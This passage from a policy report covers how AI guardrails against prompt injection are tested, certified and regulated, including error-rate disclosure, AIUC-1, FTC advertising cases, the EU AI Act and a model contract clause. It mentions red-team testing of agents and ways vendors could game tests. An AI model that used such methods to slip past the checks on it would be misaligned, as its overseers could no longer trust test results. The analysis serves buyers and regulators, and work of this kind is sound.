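The draft's section on reporting supports several fields of the sheet. It recommends that testers give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims broader than the test supports (Smith, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, 2026). It also suggests publishing results for individual test items and releasing transcripts (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). The Princeton researchers wanted testers to report worst cases and differences between repeated runs too, because an average counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted database as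 equal failures. A guardrail's average miss rate likewise counts minor and serious misses equally.

AI 800-2 mainly concerns what models can do, so it has no equivalent of the fixed false-positive rates or the breakdown of harmless traffic. Two other NIST projects are relevant. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) plans templates for describing datasets and models, but leaves whole AI systems for later because their documentation is less developed. A commercial guardrail often combines several models with rules and settings, so it probably counts as a whole system. In August 2026, NIST also released AI 200-2, a draft framework for organizations designing their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Comments closed on 6 October. A buyer could use the framework to plan an acceptance test,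 but it favours customized assessments, and a disclosure sheet requires every vendor to run the same test.

The 2026 proposals specifically for guardrails, from SecureIQLab, NSS Labs (2026) and AMTSO, cover how to run a test but not what vendors should publish so that buyers can compare products. NSS Labs tests each product on its documented features, which is fair to specialized products but may leave two reports with few tests in common.

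### Getting vendors to fill it in

A good format doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Reuel and colleagues found that half of the benchmarks they collected had less than about 11% of the recommended documentation. Of the results they examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same result, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of those details and the developers none. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms completed by hand have rarely caught on, so their system extracts most fields from existing sources. Guardrail vendors could similarly have testing software fill in their sheets and publish them as structured data.

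Small vendors may object that they can't afford the tests. Much of the sheet costs almost nothing to fill in, including the version, settings, labelling rule, training data and funding. The harmless items cost more, because two people would each need about 56 hours to label 10,000 of them. Vendors could split that cost by using a shared set, but they would have to send their products to whoever holds the set to keep its contents secret.

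Constellation Network published its results in a technical report by two of its engineers before Gate AI launched, so a small team can run a detailed self-test on public data. Unpublished attacks, an outside laboratory and 80 hours of adaptive testing are harder to afford. A small vendor could honestly write "not tested" in those rows, but that would make a good product look worse than a mediocre one from a company with a larger budget. Unless buyers or a public body share the cost, the sheet will favour large vendors to some extent.

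## Who could test and certify AI safety tools

Vendors already show buyers certificates for AI products, but most cover how a company manages AI or how a whole AI agent behaves. Someone else would have to measure how many attacks a guardrail misses and how much harmless use it blocks.

### What current certificates attest

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes it as covering policies, governance structures and management processes. A guardrail vendor could meet it by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks, and still sell a product that misses half of all attacks. The certificate is better evidence that the vendor has a process for dealing with reported weaknesses than that its product detects attacks.

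AIUC-1, launched in 2025, comes closer to a test of effectiveness. It certifies AI agents rather than guardrails, but an agent's owner might cite the certificate as evidence that the agent's guardrails work. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also sells insurance for agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* explains that accredited auditors check a company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

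The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 calls for testing at least every three months. The tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful or out-of-scope answers, hallucinations, unsafe tool calls and risks specific to the customer. The text sets no numerical pass level and doesn't require companies to publish error rates. ElevenLabs, a certified voice AI company, reports that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, but buyers have to ask for them.

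Those results describe the whole agent, so when an attack fails, the guardrail may have let it through and the model refused it. The required tests also don't measure how much harmless use the agent blocks. An agent that refused every request would produce no harmful answers, hallucinations or unsafe tool calls.

Under a separate AIUC-1 requirement for filtering inputs, a company should install automated moderation tools, but it only "may" check the filter's false positives and false negatives. Another requirement, meant to keep useful information from attackers, gives performance metrics as an example of what a company might avoid disclosing. A vendor could cite that as a reason to withhold its error rates.

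Other schemes also check that testing takes place. HITRUST, which certifies information security, requires security assessments such as red teaming at least once a year, and its assessors examine the policies and procedures behind them. Auditors following the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* also look for procedures. An auditor can confirm that a company tests its guardrail every year without finding out whether the guardrail performed well.

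### How a badge becomes another checkbox

AIUC-1 certification can become another checkbox on a feature list, like "prompt injection: yes". According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certified company gets both an audit report with results and a badge for its website and sales material. Buyers will see the badge first, and many may never read the report.

The badge also doesn't show what the certificate covers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. He advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly test. AIUC warns that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the product safely.

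Before the tests, AIUC helps the company find and fix gaps in its controls. Sigman, whose firm Schellman audits companies for AIUC-1, says the whole process takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's help probably makes agents safer, but it also means AIUC tests systems it has advised on.

Online trust seals show that a badge can mean something very different from what buyers think it means. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each web form a different email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

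| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy sites. The difference remained when he compared only sites with web forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

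Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the companies that seek a certificate are disproportionately the bad ones. Sites with something to hide had good reason to want TRUSTe's seal, and they could get it easily because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements. TRUSTe earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for turning one away. It revoked only two certificates in ten years. It decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

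Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to learn not to trust the seal, which let later members profit from the reputation of the first ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. SiteAdvisor also measured spam and spyware, which the rules for TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't restrict, so the study can't show that TRUSTe misapplied its rules. It does show that visitors were wrong to treat a privacy seal as a sign of general safety. A guardrail buyer could make the same mistake with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

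AIUC-1 should suffer less from adverse selection than TRUSTe did, because AIUC runs simulated attacks on the agents itself. *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, makes this argument and says that a company either passes thousands of these attacks or doesn't. But without a published pass level, a buyer can't tell how hard the test is to pass.

### The possible testers

| Tester | Independence | Access | Money and speed | Work on guardrails by late 2026 |
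|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics and non-profits | Often have nothing to sell | Depends on vendors' trials and terms | Small grants; months per study | Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems; Palit and Woods tested seven products |
| Commercial laboratories | Vendors are often customers | Can buy products | Can afford permanent staff and repeat tests | SecureIQLab and NSS Labs have published methods, but apparently no comparisons of guardrails |
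| Industry bodies | Members often have products at stake | Good for members' products | Membership fees; agreement takes time | AMTSO has drafted guidelines; MLCommons has concentrated on models |
| Government institutes | Nothing to sell, but priorities can change with governments | Can negotiate it or require it by law | Public budgets; can run tests for years | CAISI and UK AISI have mostly tested models and agents |
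| Insurers | Lose money on bad risks, but earn it from premiums | Can make it a condition of cover | Premiums; AIUC tests quarterly | AIUC tests whole agents |

Academics have produced the most useful public comparisons so far, but they can't easily keep them current. Palit and Woods were surveying the market in August 2024 but didn't publish until May 2025. GuardBench, an academic benchmark, combines 40 datasets, but Waibl and colleagues note that it predates the current guardrails. Their own public leaderboard will also become outdated unless someone pays for new tests.

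Commercial laboratories are better placed to repeat a test every few months, and their tests can lead vendors to fix products. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* describes a test of seven network firewalls by the non-profit CyberRatings and its testing partner, NSS Labs. The testers found ways for attackers to get past widely used products, and two vendors then issued fixes. For guardrails, NSS Labs's lead partner is Keysight Technologies, which makes test equipment, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *NSS Labs issues whitepapers on enterprise AI governance, launches testing initiative* (2026). SecureIQLab's test is further along but excludes standalone firewalls for agents.

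Industry bodies are more useful for agreeing on methods than for judging their members' products. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents large AI developers, describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider checks a developer's own evaluation, for example by repeating some of its tests. This could be a cheap check on a guardrail vendor's figures. The outsider would also have to review the choice of prompts, since repeating an easy test would only confirm a flattering result.

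Government institutes have no products to sell and can keep a test set secret for years. NIST's face recognition tests show that a public agency can compare commercial products continuously. UK AISI has helped fund BELLS-O, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published its own comparison of commercial guardrails.

AIUC's founders argue that their company, as an insurer, has a reason to test honestly because it would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Zeltser is more doubtful because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

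Which incentive is stronger depends on the amounts. Suppose certifying and insuring a weak agent brings in $50,000 a year. The insurer profits if the agent's expected claims are $20,000 a year and loses money if they are $200,000. Insurance therefore encourages strictness mainly about failures that are expensive and covered by the policy. It does little to reduce false positives, because the insurer pays nothing when a guardrail turns away a harmless customer. An insurer's test would need a separate limit on those.

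The best arrangement for testing guardrails would probably divide the work. A public institute or a non-profit with long-term funding could hold the secret prompts and set the rules, and commercial laboratories could run the tests. Insurers could contribute records of real losses, which no benchmark contains.

### Who pays and who picks the laboratory

If vendors choose and pay the laboratory, as they do under Common Criteria, a strict laboratory risks losing their business. A fixed fee, due whatever the result, removes the direct reward for a pass, but a vendor could still switch to a more lenient laboratory next year. To prevent that, vendors could pay into a common fund, and the body that runs the scheme could assign laboratories at random.

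Buyers could pay instead. If a test costs $60,000, 100 buyers could split the cost at $600 each, but companies that didn't contribute would also benefit once the results were public. SecureIQLab pays for its own test, which avoids this problem, but vendors with good scores are the most likely buyers of its marketing rights, so it earns more if many products do well.

### Secret prompts and the product as sold

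Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder for vendors to train their products on the test, but also harder for anyone to spot bad labels. As a compromise, Waibl and colleagues put their datasets behind access controls. A permanent scheme could replace a third of its prompts each quarter and publish the old ones. Vendors could then dispute the labels, and researchers could check whether the test had been fair, without seeing the prompts still in use.

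The laboratory should buy an ordinary customer account, because a vendor that supplies the product for a test can send a specially tuned version. The vendor should still be able to specify the settings, provided it recommends the same settings to customers. If the laboratory chose them itself, a configuration mistake could spoil the result, as NSS Labs acknowledged in its dispute with CrowdStrike.

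A vendor might also recognize the laboratory's account and treat it differently. To check, the laboratory could later send 400 similar attacks from an account in another company's name. If detection fell from 90% to 80%, the drop would be far too large to attribute to chance.

### Pass marks and repeated attempts

A pass mark makes a certificate easy to use but leaves out most of the test's findings. With a pass mark of 80%, products that catch 81% and 97% of attacks get the same badge. Published rates let a shop and a bank choose different products, but a hurried buyer may overlook a very bad rate. A certification scheme could set a lenient maximum for both error rates and require vendors to show the measured rates on the badge.

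With any pass mark, vendors can also improve their chance of passing by retaking the test. A biometric product exactly at FIDO's accuracy limit passes about one time in five. If its vendor could run five independent tests and report only the best, the chance of passing would rise to 67%. The scheme therefore has to publish failed attempts, or at least count them.

### Retesting, withdrawal and the right to reply

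Current schemes retest at very different intervals. AIUC tests quarterly. AI CERTs' *UL 3115* describes a safety certificate for AI products that lasts three years, with annual checks. Three years is far too long for a guardrail that changes daily.

AIUC recommends reassessing an AI system after material changes, including a new model version, different guardrails or a change in the threats it faces. It prefers to retest only the affected parts, which saves money if the company can show that the change didn't affect the rest. For guardrails, a laboratory could run a small test every month and repeat the full test when the results shift.

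AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that should need a manager's approval. If a guardrail's detection rate falls from 95% to 86%, the change is less than 10%, but the guardrail misses nearly three times as many attacks. A better trigger would track changes in the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately.

TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years suggest that a certifier shouldn't have sole control over withdrawing certificates. A certifier that withdraws one loses a customer and draws attention to its own mistake. The rules could instead require automatic suspension when a product falls below the minimum or its vendor refuses a retest. The badge should link to a public register, so buyers can see whether a certificate is still valid. Edelman also suggests publishing complaints and making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes. Liability would make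 them more careful, but it would also raise their fees.

Vendors should have a fixed period to challenge errors before publication, as they do under AMTSO's standard, but they should not be able to block publication. If the laboratory disagrees with a challenge, it can print the vendor's reply beside the result. TRUSTe's reply to Edelman, for instance, included a rejection rate that helps readers judge the dispute.

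### Should certification be mandatory?

A government could ban the sale of guardrails that lack a certificate, but the cost of certification would fall most heavily on small vendors. A fee of $100,000 a year would be 10% of revenue for a vendor with $1 million in sales and 0.1% for one with $100 million. Free detectors such as PIGuard, which did better than most commercial products on some tests, might have nobody to pay for their certification. Large vendors could also influence the rules through the committees that write them.

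Delays in certification could make customers less safe. If every update had to go through a process as long as AIUC-1's, a fix for a new attack might wait four to eight weeks. BBBOnLine, which vetted applicants for its privacy seal more thoroughly than TRUSTe did, built up a backlog after issuing only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants. Its members looked safer than uncertified sites, but Edelman's data included only 287 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

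Mandatory tests would also lag behind attackers, and vendors would focus on defending against the attacks on the official list. If most companies relied on the same test, they could all miss the same weakness. AIUC, which would profit from wider certification, acknowledges that depending on a few testers or methods can cause "correlated false confidence". The law may be unclear too. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the EU's existing requirements for high-risk AI systems.

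The main argument for compulsory testing is that vendors who expect poor scores can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Buyers also don't bear all the harm when a tool fails. If a guardrail doesn't stop a hospital's agent from leaking medical records, the patients suffer, though they had no say in which product the hospital bought.

These arguments support compulsory testing and disclosure better than a ban on uncertified products. A rule could require vendors to publish independently measured error rates but let them release updates immediately and retest afterwards, which would avoid most of the delay. Public money could pay for testing free tools and those from the smallest vendors. Edelman cites an economic model of online privacy in which mandatory government standards make sense only for the most serious harms. By that reasoning, a compulsory pass mark might be justified for guardrails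 on agents that move money or handle medical records, but not for those on a shop's chatbot.

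## What advertising law, AI rules and contracts require of a claim

No US or EU law seems to require guardrail vendors to publish error rates. But a vendor that advertises one in the United States must already have evidence for it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule, which lawyers call substantiation.

### Evidence before the claim

An advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before making it, according to a policy statement by the FTC (1984). A vendor that advertises 98% detection without having tested its tool breaks the law even if a later test finds 98%, though the FTC may decide not to sue.

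How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that mentions tests must have at least those tests. The rule also covers implied claims that customers could reasonably take from the advertisement.

### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado hadn't built or tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing.

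Workado took its figure from the students' results on academic text. The students had also published much worse results for other text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC then confused the two measures. In its press release, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy and compared the tool to a coin toss. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing, but the model flagged only about 4% of the human texts if both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. Workado's claim was unsupported either way, but the press release would mislead customers about how the tool fails.

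The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. Workado must keep records of where its test data came from, how it kept training data out of the test, and why the data suits the expected use. It must also keep any confusion matrices, the tables of correct and incorrect results used to calculate error rates. These records would fill much of a disclosure sheet, but the order doesn't give buyers access to them. Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement. It paid nothing, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

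Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, and one wanted Workado to publish its tools' effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined both requests. The FTC's earlier summary, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), described a requirement that Workado post a statement of its supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include this requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to it.

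### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. As with many guardrails, there may have been no sensitivity setting at which both claims were true.

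Evolv also advertised a test by a "fully independent" third party. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarizes the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at their conferences. A guardrail buyer should ask who edited a test report as well as who paid for it.

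A court approved the settlement in December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), prohibits unsupported claims about detection accuracy and false alarm rates. It also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying could not cancel, presumably because they had already seen how the scanners performed.

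The order did not require refunds. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling limits the FTC to orders about future conduct when it sues under the part of the law it used here. Ferguson thought even the right to cancel was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority.

### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals an AI product that drafts clinical notes, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. Texas found the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

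To be 95% confident of a rate that low, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. The company was in effect claiming that fewer than about 54 of them contained a severe hallucination.

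"Severe" also has no standard meaning. Under the 2024 settlement, which lasts five years, Pieces must explain its metrics clearly in its advertising or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its rate accurately.

### How enforcement has moved in 2026

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 over exaggerated claims about AI. Seven of the latest eight concerned marketing to other businesses, which are the main customers for guardrails.

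The most recent of the 13 was against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms. They sold small businesses an AI service called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up conversations through smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms resold email lists from data brokers at a markup. The firms agreed to pay $930,000, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August. If they had refused to settle, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then file a second case in federal court to get any money.

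The FTC has become less willing to hold AI companies responsible for what their customers do. In December 2025, it set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, calls this a dual approach, in which the FTC leaves AI tools alone but still pursues false claims about them. A guardrail vendor that overstates its detection rate would be making such a claim.

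In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement aimed mainly at companies that secretly steer their models' answers for ideological reasons. DiResta explains that, under the proposal, misrepresenting how often a system gives inaccurate outputs could also be deceptive. The same reasoning would extend to misrepresenting a guardrail's miss rate.

### Does the law reward vagueness?

The FTC took action against Workado partly because the company had published a number that the FTC could check. If Workado had advertised only that its tool "detects AI-written text", the FTC would have had a much weaker case, because the tool did detect some. The next table compares what the FTC would have to show to challenge different kinds of claim.

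| Claim | What the FTC would have to show |
|---|---|
| "98.3% accurate" | The company had no adequate test on the kind of text its customers submit |
| "Detects all weapons" | The product missed one |
| "Up to 99 percent efficacy" | Customers take this as a typical result, and typical results are much lower |
| "Prompt injection: yes" | The function doesn't exist, or customers take the tick to promise more than the product delivers |
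| "Your trusted partner in AI security" | Probably nothing would be enough |

The last claim, an invented one, is puffery, and advertisers don't need evidence for puffery. The advertisers' association ANA (2024) defines it as obvious exaggeration and other claims that nobody can measure.

Adding "up to" to a claim gives a vendor limited protection. In 2012, the FTC settled with five window sellers that had advertised energy savings of "up to" a given percentage. The settlements required evidence that all or almost all customers would get the maximum. CrowdStrike's claim of "up to 99 percent efficacy" could require the same evidence, depending on how customers understand the advertisement.

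A bare tick is harder to challenge. Cox Media Group also made a claim without an error rate, but the FTC could attack it because the advertised function didn't exist. A guardrail that catches 22% of attacks does perform its advertised function. The FTC could argue that a tick implies reasonably good performance, but it would have to show that customers read it that way. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, notes that when an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence of how customers interpret it.

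The law therefore rewards vagueness to some extent. A vendor that publishes "83% detection, 1% false positives" has to keep evidence for both figures and update them when the product changes, while a competitor that only ticks a checkbox has little to substantiate. This burden is lighter for a vendor that has already tested its product well, because the test that produced the figures is also its legal evidence, but a vendor with a poor product has a strong incentive to stay vague.

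A disclosure duty would remove that option by requiring every vendor selling a guardrail to publish both error rates from a standard test. The substantiation rule would then apply to those figures. The FTC's 1979 R-value rule similarly requires home insulation manufacturers to measure how well their products resist heat flow, using standard methods, and disclose the result. The duty should apply regardless of what a vendor's advertisements say, because otherwise vendors could avoid it by replacing "detects prompt injection" with puffery.

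The FTC is unlikely to impose such a duty soon. It wouldn't impose one even on Workado, and current federal policy is to avoid burdening AI companies.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose how accurate their systems are. Under Article 15, they must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare that level, with the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must give the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it.

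The Act sets no minimum and lets the provider choose the metrics. A provider might therefore comply with the wording by declaring 98% accuracy without reporting a miss rate or a false-positive rate.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendments in the Digital Omnibus package postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

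Most guardrails sold separately will fall outside the duties even then. The Act lists particular uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams, and filtering a chatbot's prompts isn't among them. The list does include safety components of critical infrastructure such as power grids, but the preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

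A guardrail can still be part of a high-risk system. A company that sells a hiring tool with a guardrail inside has to declare the accuracy of the whole tool, but nothing in Article 13 or 15 specifically requires separate error rates for the guardrail. However, Article 25 requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give the company the information it needs to comply, and the company could use that agreement to demand the guardrail's error rates. Suppliers of most free, open-source components are exempt.

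### State laws and public purchasing

Some US states already require error rates for face recognition. A Washington law passed in 2020 makes government agencies report a system's rate of false matches before they use it, and explain how they will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%. Agencies must also require the vendor to give outsiders a way to test the system. Virginia lets local police use only algorithms that have achieved at least 98% true positives in NIST's tests, on photos relevant to the intended use.

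A guardrail version of Virginia's rule would also need to limit false positives, as NIST's fixed false match rate does in face recognition.

General rules on AI are less specific. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to tell their customers how they had evaluated performance, but it didn't prescribe error rates. In federal purchasing, a 2025 White House memorandum required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it but let them choose the measures.

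A state that required guardrail vendors to disclose error rates might face a federal challenge. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC argues that federal law overrides Colorado's Act where the two conflict. But the FTC objects to laws that make companies alter their models' outputs, and a vendor can publish a guardrail's miss rate without altering any outputs.

### Putting error rates in a contract

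A buyer can get much of this protection now by writing the error rates into the purchase contract. Most of Evolv's customers were in multi-year deals, and the order that let some schools leave came more than two years after the stabbing. A performance clause could have let them leave after a failed test.

Buyers have some protection without such a clause. Ferguson explains that under US common law, a customer can cancel a contract that the seller obtained through a material misrepresentation and get its money back. But the customer has to prove the misrepresentation, which is difficult if the seller only ticked a box. Many contracts also exclude promises made in marketing material, so the figures have to be in the contract itself.

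The next table gives a model clause for an invented company buying a guardrail for its email assistant. The clause builds on the company's acceptance test and replaces the question in the top row. A lawyer would need to adapt it.

| Checkbox question | "Does the product detect prompt injection? Yes / No" |
|---|---|
| **Rates** | At the "strict" setting, with only the injection detector on, the product flags at least 85% of attacks and at most 0.5% of harmless emails. |
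| **Test set** | An outside tester chooses 500 attacks and 3,000 harmless emails, following the attack types and labelling rules attached to this contract. The vendor doesn't see them before the test. |
| **Testing and publication** | The customer may have the test repeated every three months and may publish the results after giving the vendor 14 days to comment. |
| **Updates** | The vendor gives 14 days' notice before changing the detector, its settings or the model behind it. It may release urgent fixes at once if it reports them within two days. |
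| **Remedy** | If the product flags fewer than 409 attacks or more than 23 harmless emails, the vendor has 30 days to fix it. If it then fails a second test on new items, the customer may cancel and get back any fees paid in advance. |

The limits in the last row are looser than the promised rates to allow for chance. At exactly the promised rates, a product would be expected to catch 425 attacks and flag 15 harmless emails, but it would miss each of those targets nearly half the time. With the looser limits, it would fail a test about 4% of the time, and two in a row less than 0.2% of the time. If its detection rate had fallen to 80%, it would fail the first test more than 80% of the time.

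Vendors have good reasons to resist parts of this clause. They don't control what attackers invent, so a product's detection rate can fall without any change to the product. The clause therefore specifies the types of attack when the parties sign. The tester can report results on new types separately, with no penalty for the vendor, although these may be the attacks that worry the buyer most.

The notice period won't work for a product that changes daily, so its vendor could instead agree to monthly tests and give advance notice of only major changes. Vendors may also fear that a promised rate will be used as evidence against them after a costly breach. Limiting the remedy to cancellation and a refund makes the promise easier to accept, but the buyer then bears the cost of the breach.

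The right to publish performance data will probably be the hardest term to win, since some vendors' standard contracts forbid it. A vendor that gives even one customer this right also lets its competitors see the results. Large companies and governments have the most power to insist on it, and the results they publish would help buyers that can't. A small company could instead ask for a free trial and a monthly contract, which would let it leave if the tool performs badly in the company's own tests.
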